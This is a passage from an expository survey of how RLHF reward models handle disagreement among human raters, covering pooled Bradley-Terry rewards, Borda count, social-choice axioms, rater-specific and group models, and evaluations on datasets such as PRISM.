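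Researchers have trained rater-specific models on PRISM, which suggests that scarce data did not rule out trying the same with earlier datasets. In the version of PRISM that Li and colleagues use, about 1,500 people supplied 10,413 samples, or about seven each. With seven labels, k in the example above would be only 0.22. InstructGPT's raters each provided over a hundred times as much data. The early datasets were well suited to learning a few people's tastes in detail but poorly suited to learning how tastes vary across the public, since 40 contractors are a small and unusual sample of it.

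### Learning from anonymous labels

When the rater codes are gone, a developer can still try to work out which preferences people might have and ask each new user which ones apply. Kalra and colleagues do this for simulated control tasks such as highway driving, where one user may care most about speed and another about avoiding collisions. Their method adapts decomposed reward models, a 2025 technique for language models.

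The method starts with a network that turns each trajectory, a record of what the agent saw and did, into a list of numbers. The network learns, without any preference labels, to give similar numbers to two partly hidden copies of one trajectory and different numbers to another trajectory.

The researchers subtract the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's for every comparison in the crowd's data. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. One direction might roughly correspond to speed. They keep each direction and its opposite because some users want more speed and others want less.

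A new user then answers a few questions, and each direction w receives a weight proportional to

exp( average of log σ( w · d ) )

where d is the difference between the trajectory the user chose and the one she rejected, w · d measures how far her choice lies along the direction, and σ is the logistic function from the pairwise loss. If her choices always lie two units along the speed direction, that direction gets 0.88 and its opposite 0.12 before the weights are scaled to add up to one. If her choices have nothing to do with speed, both get 0.5 and cancel out. The weighted directions add up to a personal reward function, and the researchers train a policy on it.

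Kalra and colleagues report that this method predicts new users' preferences more accurately than variational preference learning, an earlier method that needs rater identities, and takes far fewer resources to train. It also works with any number of questions, while the earlier method requires a fixed number. The comparison is between two whole methods, so it doesn't show that identities are useless. The researchers also built a version that uses identities, training the network to place trajectories preferred by the same person close together.

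In the anonymous version, the crowd's choices have little effect on the directions. PCA works with products of the numbers in each difference. Swapping the preferred and rejected trajectories reverses the sign of every number, which leaves the products unchanged. As the formulas stand, the choices can affect the directions only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts at the start. The directions therefore mostly describe how the trajectories vary, and a unanimous crowd could produce many of the same directions as a divided one. The new user's answers make the reward personal. That is reasonable for a robot in one person's home, but it is little help to a developer who wants to know what past raters disagreed about.

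Anonymous labels omit some facts about the raters that no method can recover. Suppose each rater has fixed tastes, and the labels show that 30% of raters want short answers and 30% want answers without headings or lists. These could be the same people or two entirely separate groups, so the share who want both could be anything from zero to 30%. If each label carried a rater code, a developer could check how the people who chose short answers had judged formatting.

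Even the 30% is uncertain if raters worked at different speeds, because 30% of the labels could come from 30% of the raters or from a single prolific one. The gap between the share of labels and the share of raters could be large in Anthropic's data, where a few people gave most of the labels. Anthropic could settle such questions if it still has the worker IDs, but nobody can settle them from the published files alone.

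## What a reward fitted to pooled raters represents

A company that releases one assistant has to decide how it will answer, even if labels are cheap and each one carries a rater ID. The need for a single model therefore seems like a principled reason to pool raters. If raters are only applying the designers' standard, their disagreements are mistakes, and there are no competing preferences to weigh. But if they want different things, the developer needs to know what a single score fitted to all of them measures.

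### One model, one answer

A deployed model given only a prompt produces each possible response with a fixed probability. When people disagree about the best response, those probabilities suit some of them better than others, so someone has to decide how much each person's preference counts.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in the InstructGPT paper that nobody can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, or one whose trade-offs everyone would endorse. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give two reasons for wanting a single policy anyway. A developer often can't tell what kind of user is typing, and on some questions a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety may matter more than personal taste.

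Someone has to choose how to combine raters' scores, but that choice doesn't have to be made implicitly in the reward model's loss. A developer could keep each rater's scores separate, combine them afterwards by a stated rule, and still train a single policy.

A single set of weights can produce different answers for different people. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can be conditioned on a group's preferences, or that users can easily prompt or fine-tune to represent different groups. They warn that such models might still affect people outside the group. Someone would also have to decide which groups to represent and how people could opt out.

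Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, show what an openly stated choice can look like. They divide a limited budget of human labels among simulated people, and an AI model guesses the remaining preferences. They judge each division by

Σ wᵢ h(Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ measures how accurately the training data represents person i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and h is a curve that can give extra credit for helping the people whom the data represents worst. Equal weights and a straight line for h maximise average accuracy. In another setting, the researchers doubled the weights of a designated tenth of the people and bent the curve strongly towards the worst represented. Anyone who objects can point to the number they would change. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such number, although it also weighs people against each other.

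### Two groups and one score

Suppose 60% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 3. On average, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 1.2, so a developer who wants the highest average value should prefer B.

If raters always choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The loss is smallest when the reward model predicts that 60%, which makes A's reward higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The policy then learns to favour A. It would do so even if B's supporters valued B at 300, because an error-free choice shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much.

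If raters make errors the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they choose A with probability σ(value of A − value of B). A's supporters then choose A 73% of the time, and B's supporters choose A 5% of the time. A's share of the choices falls to about 46%, and the fitted reward for B is 0.17 higher than for A.

| How raters choose | A's supporters choose A | B's supporters choose A | A's overall share | Reward lead |
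|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without error | 100% | 0% | 60% | A by 0.41 |
| Logistic, all values doubled | 88% | 0.2% | 53% | A by 0.12 |
| Logistic | 73% | 5% | 46% | B by 0.17 |

The outcome depends on the error model because errors reflect how much people care. A's supporters see little difference between the responses, so they often pick B by mistake, while B's supporters rarely make the opposite mistake. Doubling every value, as in the middle row, is equivalent to making the raters more sensitive to the same differences. A developer who trained raters to make fewer mistakes could therefore turn B's lead into a lead for A, even though A has the lower average value.

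Even in the bottom row, the reward model understates B's average advantage of 0.6. However much B's supporters value B, they can't choose A less than 0% of the time, so B's lead can't exceed 0.25.

The bottom row also treats carelessness as indifference. A tired rater may often make mistakes on questions she cares about, and the reward model would then represent her preferences as weak. Raters contradict themselves on some questions and hold steady views on others, so a developer can't assume either error model is right.

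### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, extend the analysis to any number of responses. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including who the rater is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a rater will prefer it to another response.

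The proof uses the fact that when the loss stops falling, each response's average predicted win rate against the others matches its observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores are in the same order as the observed win rates. A small penalty on large scores guarantees a unique solution and doesn't change the order.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of each pair being compared, and a reward model that can give any response any score. InstructGPT's raters saw only a handful of responses to each prompt, and a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores. A trained reward model therefore only approximates Borda count.

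Under Borda count, a response's rank can depend on which other responses the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater.

| Response | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With logistic errors, raters who compare P and Q directly choose Q 50.2% of the time. They choose P over R 57% of the time and Q over R 52% of the time. If the developer raises R's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4%, P's fitted reward overtakes Q's, even with unlimited data.

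To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the values behind answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%).

In another of their examples, one third of raters value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third reverse the values for long and short. The rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium has the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". If raters make logistic errors, though, the medium summary beats each rival only 50.3% of the time, compared with 67% if they never err. It is also debatable whether medium is the wrong answer, since a long summary is worth nothing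 to two thirds of these raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average value give the same ranking if raters' values vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to another. Disagreements about minor matters of style may come close to meeting these conditions. The two-group example doesn't meet them, because the groups' values differ by 3 for B and only 1 for A.

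Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on a reward fitted to everyone's choices leads the assistant to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need it. A reward that measured average value across users would keep the information in. But they also warn that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous when the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful.

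### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. If B's supporters in the two-group example valued B at 1 instead of 3, A would have the higher average value (0.6 against 0.4), but error-free raters would still make the same choices.

The problem remains when raters' errors are logistic. If 40% of raters value A 10 points above B, and 60% value B 2.24 points above A, the whole group chooses A about 46% of the time, the same rate as the raters in the bottom row of the first table, yet their average value favours A. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any continuous model of how values affect choices.

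The developer can learn more by knowing which labels came from the same person. If every rater had a 46% chance of choosing A, a rater who judged the pair twice would choose A both times 21% of the time. In the two-group population with logistic errors, that figure is 32%, because the same people tend to choose A both times. Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked labels to estimate this excess over the 21% figure, then use the estimate to correct DPO's objective for differences between raters. The correction is approximate, but it needs only a code that links each rater's labels, and OpenAI had such a code.

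Pooling did fairly well in one experiment, which used Anthropic's preference data relabelled as if three types of rater had judged it, one favouring long texts, one short and one medium. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. Another, trained on labels that all three types had agreed on, reached 93.9%. Real raters differ about more than length, so pooling could reduce accuracy more in practice.

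Even a developer who knew each group's values would have to choose how to combine them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary constants in the learned rewards. Comparisons show only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores fits the data equally well. The order of the averages stays the same, but a rule that picks the response with the highest minimum score may then pick a different one. In the two-group example, that rule picks A if B's supporters get the extra 5 points and B if A's supporters get them.

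This makes it hard to protect the worst-off group, but the developer could set the zero point, for instance by scoring every response relative to a reference answer. Shirali and colleagues also call aggregation a social and policy question rather than one mathematics can settle, and say a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### How much a minority loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do want to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. They motivate this with what they call an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The distance between the pooled reward's weights and those of a particular group is then at least

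ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and D limits the size of the features. ε is how much further this group's choices are from those of a chosen reference group than any other group's are. The bound applies only if ε is positive, meaning that this group is the furthest from the reference group. A second theorem shows that a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the group's own best policy by at least an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

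"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues recommend. The theorem formalizes what Ouyang and colleagues had conceded, but it doesn't show that another way of combining preferences would serve everyone better.

In the paper's experiment on pooling, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes, and the researchers trained one reward model on their choices, mixed in various proportions. The last column below averages the model's accuracy on the two groups, weighted by group size, to give its overall accuracy on a test set with the same mixture of users.

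| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

With a two-to-one majority, the reward model was slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the minority's choices. At ten to one, it was wrong about the minority most of the time, but its weighted accuracy was no lower than with equal groups. A developer who looked only at accuracy on pooled test data would not notice these errors.

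### Unanimous preferences that a reward can reverse

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test pooling against two conditions from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to produce the ranking that matches the majority's choice on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can represent it. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses can violate both conditions, even when every rater supplies a complete ranking.

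The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If the reward model can instead give each response any score, and raters compare every pair equally often, it ranks responses by Borda count, which can overrule a majority but never reverses a unanimous preference. Pooling therefore breaks Pareto optimality only when the reward model is also limited.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a fitted reward can reverse a preference, using an example with only one rater. Each response has two features, and the rater gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers c to b. If the reward's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit gives the first feature a weight of nearly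 1 and the second about 0.06. This fit separates a clearly from b and c, but it ranks c below b.

Disagreement among raters limits the weights much as an outside constraint does. When raters disagree on a comparison, a large score difference in either direction produces a high loss on some rater's choice, so training keeps the weights small. Frequent comparisons and those between very different responses then influence the weights most, and the reward can misrank responses that differ only slightly, even when all the raters agree on which is better.

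A more flexible reward model doesn't rule this out. Hollender and Kraiczy find violations for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. Their examples are carefully constructed, and the one for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses at exact positions, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs show that reversals can happen, but not how often. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where comparisons cover every direction evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart.

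Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a mistaken value in the proof by Ge and colleagues and say that correcting it doesn't change the result. They also designed a training method that penalizes a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this method produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry reward. Most of the violations remained, so many of them may come from the linear form rather than the loss.

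Pareto optimality probably matters little for a large pool of raters, because it applies only when they all prefer the same response. If 84% of people favour a response, 40 people choosing independently will all pick it in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the condition more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A team that collected one label per comparison couldn't have checked for violations.

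Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It gives first place to the response that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, if a linear reward can put it there without reversing a unanimous preference, then fills the other places the same way. The rule needs the majority's choice on every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from samples. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods.

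### Rewards with a variance

An ordinary reward model can represent a split vote only by scoring the two responses close together, so a pair that nobody feels strongly about gets the same small gap in scores as a pair that divides people sharply. In practice, reward models often don't shrink the gap much on disputed comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of values for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A over B is

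Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. A large standard deviation brings the prediction closer to 50%, so the model can keep two means far apart and still predict a divided vote.

They tried this on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the hidden context was which instructions a rater had followed. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that learned a range of values for each response, and scored it by the bottom of that range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Using the average of the range instead gave 32% on the jailbreaks,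 so the improvement came from scoring divisive responses cautiously.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. To fix this, the paper adds two labels for each response, indicating whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

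Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets in which preferences diverge, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But they took the threshold labels from other reward models and language models acting as judges. The variance their method learns therefore depends partly on those models' outputs, and may not measure disagreement among people well.

Adding a variance to each response's reward would not solve the problem in the two-group example. The formula gives A more than a 50% chance of winning only if A has the higher mean. A model that fits A's 60% win rate must therefore give A the higher mean, whatever the variances, even though B has the higher average value.

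Suppose the developer knew that A has a true mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and that B has a true mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.47. Ranking by the mean favours B. Subtracting one standard deviation to be cautious favours A, which then scores 0.11 while B scores −0.27. The developer could tell from the standard deviations that B divides people, but not who is on each side or how much caution is right.

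### InstructGPT's tests on new raters

Ouyang and colleagues had two pieces of evidence that their pooled reward suited people who had not contributed to it. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%, when they left one of five groups of raters out of the training data. New raters hired from the same vendors also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did.

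These results are good evidence that the reward model learned more than the habits of particular contractors. The new raters took no screening test, so the preference for InstructGPT can't come only from hiring people who agreed with the researchers.

But GPT-3 was a weak baseline. It often failed to follow instructions at all, and the training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time. People who disagree about how long an answer should be, or when a model should refuse, can still agree that following an instruction is better than ignoring it. A harder test would have been to train two policies on different groups of raters and ask each group which policy it preferred.

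The test with five groups is more demanding, but it could miss a minority whose members are spread across all five. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a reward model could be about 69% accurate overall and only 42% accurate for the minority. Nothing suggests that InstructGPT's reward model was that inaccurate for any rater. The team could have checked by calculating its accuracy for each rater, but the InstructGPT paper reports only averages.

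Neither test included people outside the vendors' workforce. The training raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. The raters also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment with new raters preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

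## Systems that kept raters separate

By March 2022, when OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, researchers studying hateful and toxic comments had built classifiers that predict each rater's label separately. Later that year, DeepMind trained a reward model that could score the same text differently for different people. The early RLHF teams could therefore have kept their raters separate, but it is less clear how much they would have gained.

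### One output per rater

The simplest design gives each rater a separate output. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used it in *Dealing with Disagreements* to classify posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. Their model starts with BERT, a language model that turns each post into 768 numbers and is shared by all raters. Each rater has a small final layer, or head, that uses these numbers to predict that rater's label. Each label adjusts BERT and the head of the rater who gave it, so no rater has to label every post. To get a single verdict, the researchers take the majority of the predicted labels.

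The data came from 18 raters, who provided around 4,800 labels each. There were 27,665 posts, and each post received about three labels. The table compares how well three designs predicted the majority's label. An F1 score of 100 means that a classifier found every hateful post and flagged nothing else.

| Design | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority votes | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
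| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with a head for each rater | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate heads added two points and increased training time by about 9%. Entirely separate models did worse than pooling, probably because each learned from only one rater's posts.

The gain was less consistent on a second dataset, in which 82 raters labelled Reddit posts for six emotions. Separate heads beat the majority-vote model on only two of the six. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, separate heads did better on four, though the two models' ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

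These tests measure how well a model predicts the majority label, but predicting the majority is not the main reason to keep raters separate. The model with separate heads scored 63.2 on individual raters' labels, but the paper gives no score for a pooled model on the same task. The paper does show that the spread of the separate heads' predictions tracked real disagreement better than the pooled model's confidence did. An RLHF team could have used this spread to find contested comparisons without paying for repeat labels.

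### Choosing a jury

Separate heads work poorly when each rater has given only a few labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each with five toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings came from 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only about 20 comments.

The researchers borrowed a method that film and shopping sites use to make recommendations. Their model combines a list of numbers for the comment, another for the rater, and others for groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The group numbers give a reasonable guess at how someone who has rated few comments would respond, and the rater's own numbers capture how that person differs from the group. The team trained the model on a single graphics card.

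A developer specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men with a certain mix of political views. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median jury's result as the verdict. The developer therefore decides openly whose ratings count and how much.

On individual ratings, the full model was off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a pooled model. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The pooled model's average error was highest for Black raters, at 1.12 points, and the full model reduced it to 0.65. When content moderators chose their own juries, the classifier's decision changed for 14% of comments.

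### From ratings to comparisons

Either design could be built into an RLHF reward model. With separate heads, the shared network would turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, and rater j's score would be w_j · h, where w_j is that rater's own list of weights. The loss for one of rater j's comparisons would be

−log σ( w_j · (h_preferred − h_rejected) )

InstructGPT's raters each ranked responses to about 825 prompts on average, fewer labels than the Gab raters gave but far more than most people in the jury study did. Assistant responses are much longer than social media comments, and people can disagree about more aspects of them, so each head might need more data. But the shared network would compute most of the representation of a long response, as it already does in a pooled reward model.

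The gains may not be as large when raters compare responses instead of scoring them. A toxicity model learns, in part, how harshly each person rates in general. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a constant for each rater was enough to make individual predictions far more accurate, but that constant cancels out when the same rater compares two responses.

Single labels also make the results harder to check. Gordon and colleagues tested their juries on 550 comments that ten people had rated, and found an average error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model. An RLHF team could have checked its predictions for individual raters on held-out comparisons, but it would have needed a sample in which many raters judged each comparison to check a predicted group verdict.

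### DeepMind's consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) applied individual predictions to a large language model. People in the UK, in small groups, each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took a group's opinions as input and generated 16 statements that the group might accept.

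A reward model then took the question, one participant's opinion and one statement as input, and predicted how strongly that participant would agree with the statement. This was repeated for every participant and statement. The model therefore predicted individual preferences, but it distinguished people by what they had written instead of by a rater code. It could make predictions for a new participant who had written a paragraph on the question, even if that person had no past labels.

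The training data resembled ordinary RLHF data. Each participant rated six statements, which the researchers turned into up to 15 pairwise comparisons. Participants rated every statement twice, and the team dropped the ratings of people who contradicted themselves too often. The early RLHF teams had left out this repeat test. The study cost about £46,000 and involved 3,211 people, about half of whom took part in collecting the training data.

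To choose a statement, the system combined the predicted scores u₁ to uₙ with a welfare function:

W = [ (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, W is the average score. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. Suppose three people would score one statement 6, 6 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4. W is higher for the first statement when α is 0 (4.67 against 4), but higher for the second when α is large, because its lowest score is 4 rather than 2. The developer can change α without retraining the reward model.

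Groups preferred the chosen statements to statements from Chinchilla given only a written prompt more than 70% of the time. Participants preferred the best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, 41% of rounds produced a statement everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

These results don't show how much the individual predictions contributed. In the closest comparison, the same fine-tuned model without the selection step did slightly but significantly worse. Bakker and colleagues did not test a pooled reward model on the same 16 statements, and such a model might have achieved much of the gain by picking the best-written one. People whose opinions the system left out agreed less with the result, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But the model that wrote the statements hadn't seen those opinions either, so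 the reward model may not have caused the difference.

The choice of welfare function did not reliably change either the average or the lowest agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already produced statements that suited the minority fairly well. If that holds for other tasks, a developer could keep people's scores separate and still get much the same output from several ways of combining them.

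A consensus statement also has a known audience, whose members have just explained their views. Someone asking an assistant for help with a cover letter usually hasn't written out any such views, so the developer would have to decide whose to use. The team also used its reward model only to select among finished statements, not to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Learning a person's taste from a few choices

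Variational Preference Learning (VPL) estimates what someone wants from a handful of earlier choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network called an encoder to read several comparisons by the same person and summarise them as a list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores a response using both the text and z. The loss is the usual pairwise one plus a penalty:

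−log σ( r(preferred, z) − r(rejected, z) ) + penalty

The encoder outputs a range of plausible values for z, and training draws one at random. The penalty keeps this range close to a standard one unless the person's choices justify moving it.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of each person's reward, so one person's scores could be ten times as large as another's and dominate policy training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the person would prefer the response to others in the data. This is the quantity behind Borda count, calculated separately for each person.

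VPL needs the same data as ordinary RLHF, plus a record of which comparisons came from the same person. The table shows how accurately it predicted choices in tests with GPT-2.

| Simulated data | Pooled reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Preferences between pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Chatbot answers, two types of user | 49.8% | 74.8% |
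| Chatbot answers, four types of user | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The users were artificial, and the tests favoured VPL. In the two-type test, one type always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which both types agreed. If the two types are equally common and disagree about every remaining pair, no pooled model can exceed 50% accuracy. With four types, some of which agreed on a given pair, VPL's gain fell from 25 points to 8.

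VPL did no better than pooling when all users had the same preferences. It kept its advantage when the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers it used to identify a user, but lost it when they flipped half, which left those answers with no information. A new user had to answer two to eight questions from a fixed set. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create their own data because there was no large, realistic dataset of preferences from diverse users.

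### Gains on real people's preferences

PRISM is the main public test of these methods on real people, but it has little data per person. In the version that *EXACT* (2026) uses, participants made an average of 19.5 comparisons each. Adapting a reward model separately to each participant gave accuracies of 49.6%, 54.8% and 58.9% with three base models, where guessing would give 50%. *Drift* (2025) uses PRISM only for qualitative checks, because each person gave at most 50 judgements, too few to train a dependable individual reward model.

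Researchers often filter people's real choices or replace them with simulated ones. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps only people with at least five comparisons, questions on which tastes might plausibly differ, and pairs on which five AI judges disagree. That leaves about half of PRISM's participants and 131 of the 13,383 users in Chatbot Arena, a dataset of ordinary chatbot conversations. A gain on such data is weak evidence of a gain on the average request to an assistant. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the participants' descriptions from PRISM but has GPT-4o make the choices. Its results therefore depend on how consistently GPT-4o plays each role.

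Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, reports a clearer comparison with pooling on people's own ratings. He first trained one reward model on PRISM participants' pooled choices. For each of 1,394 people, he then fitted a line that converts the model's score into that person's rating on a 100-point scale:

rating = slope × score + offset

He pulled each person's slope and offset towards the overall average, much as a developer could with estimates for raters who gave few labels. This required at least six ratings per person but no retraining of the reward model.

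| Method | Typical error in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 points |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 points |
| A separate line, pulled towards the average | 23.3 points |

The last method reduced the error by 8.6%, but the share of comparisons it predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%, since a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. The method corrects for differences in how people use the rating scale, which are large. *PEARL* (2026) reports that PRISM participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of more than 13 points even for the chatbot they agreed on most. Some of the improvement in jury learning may also come from correcting for these differences. Raj's result doesn't show whether a method that can reorder responses for each person would predict their choices better.

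Better-scaled rewards may still help policy training. In one of Raj's tests, reinforcement learning on the uncorrected reward failed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on the corrected reward kept working. For any one rater, though, multiplying the reward by a slope has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so a developer might get part of the benefit by adjusting that penalty, without rater codes.

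Methods that can reorder responses may cost more to run. *P-GenRM* (2026) has a language model write an evaluation for a particular user before scoring a response, which can be slower than producing a number directly. Collecting labels for each person also costs money, but a developer might not need many. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone, when the true labels came mainly from a priority group and the people whose preferences the AI predicted worst. How much labeling this would save with real people is uncertain.

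### Groups instead of individuals

A developer with too few labels per person could model groups of raters instead, but demographic groups may be poor substitutes for individuals. Raj tested whether six traits, including age, education and political orientation, explained how people used PRISM's rating scale. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's offsets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how often they agree and trains one model per group. On several subjective labelling tasks, this approach did better than both majority voting and modelling each rater, and it needed less computation than a model for every rater.

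In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, then trained separate versions of seven language models on different demographic groups' ratings. Responses from models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than responses from models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores differed by 0.049 between models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives'.

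GPT-4o-mini scored all the responses, so the experiment shows that the models behaved differently, but not that women preferred the version trained on women's ratings. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A separate model for each group would still pool most of the differences between people.

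The same study compared ways of handling several ratings of one response.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence for preserving disagreement. But the model trained on every rating received no information about who gave each one, so it also pooled the raters. It also trained on about three times as many ratings as the model that used one rater per response, which is the closest match to early RLHF. The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation, since averaging the ratings into one number per response worked almost as well.

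*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) also improved results for smaller groups without separating raters. The DPO loss contains a constant, β, that sets how decisively people choose between responses of different quality. *MixDPO* replaces this constant with a range of values learned from the data, so some choices can count as more decisive than others.

Imai and colleagues tested the new loss on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of value-laden preferences. With ordinary DPO, less common education groups in both datasets tended to have smaller preference margins, which measure how much more likely the model makes the response a person preferred than the one they rejected. On PRISM, the new loss raised the average margin when groups were weighted equally and left it about the same when comparisons were weighted equally. They also report an 11.2-point gain in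 aggregate performance on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Training used no rater codes or demographic labels, so a better loss may provide some of the benefits people hope to get from separating raters.

### Use in deployed assistants

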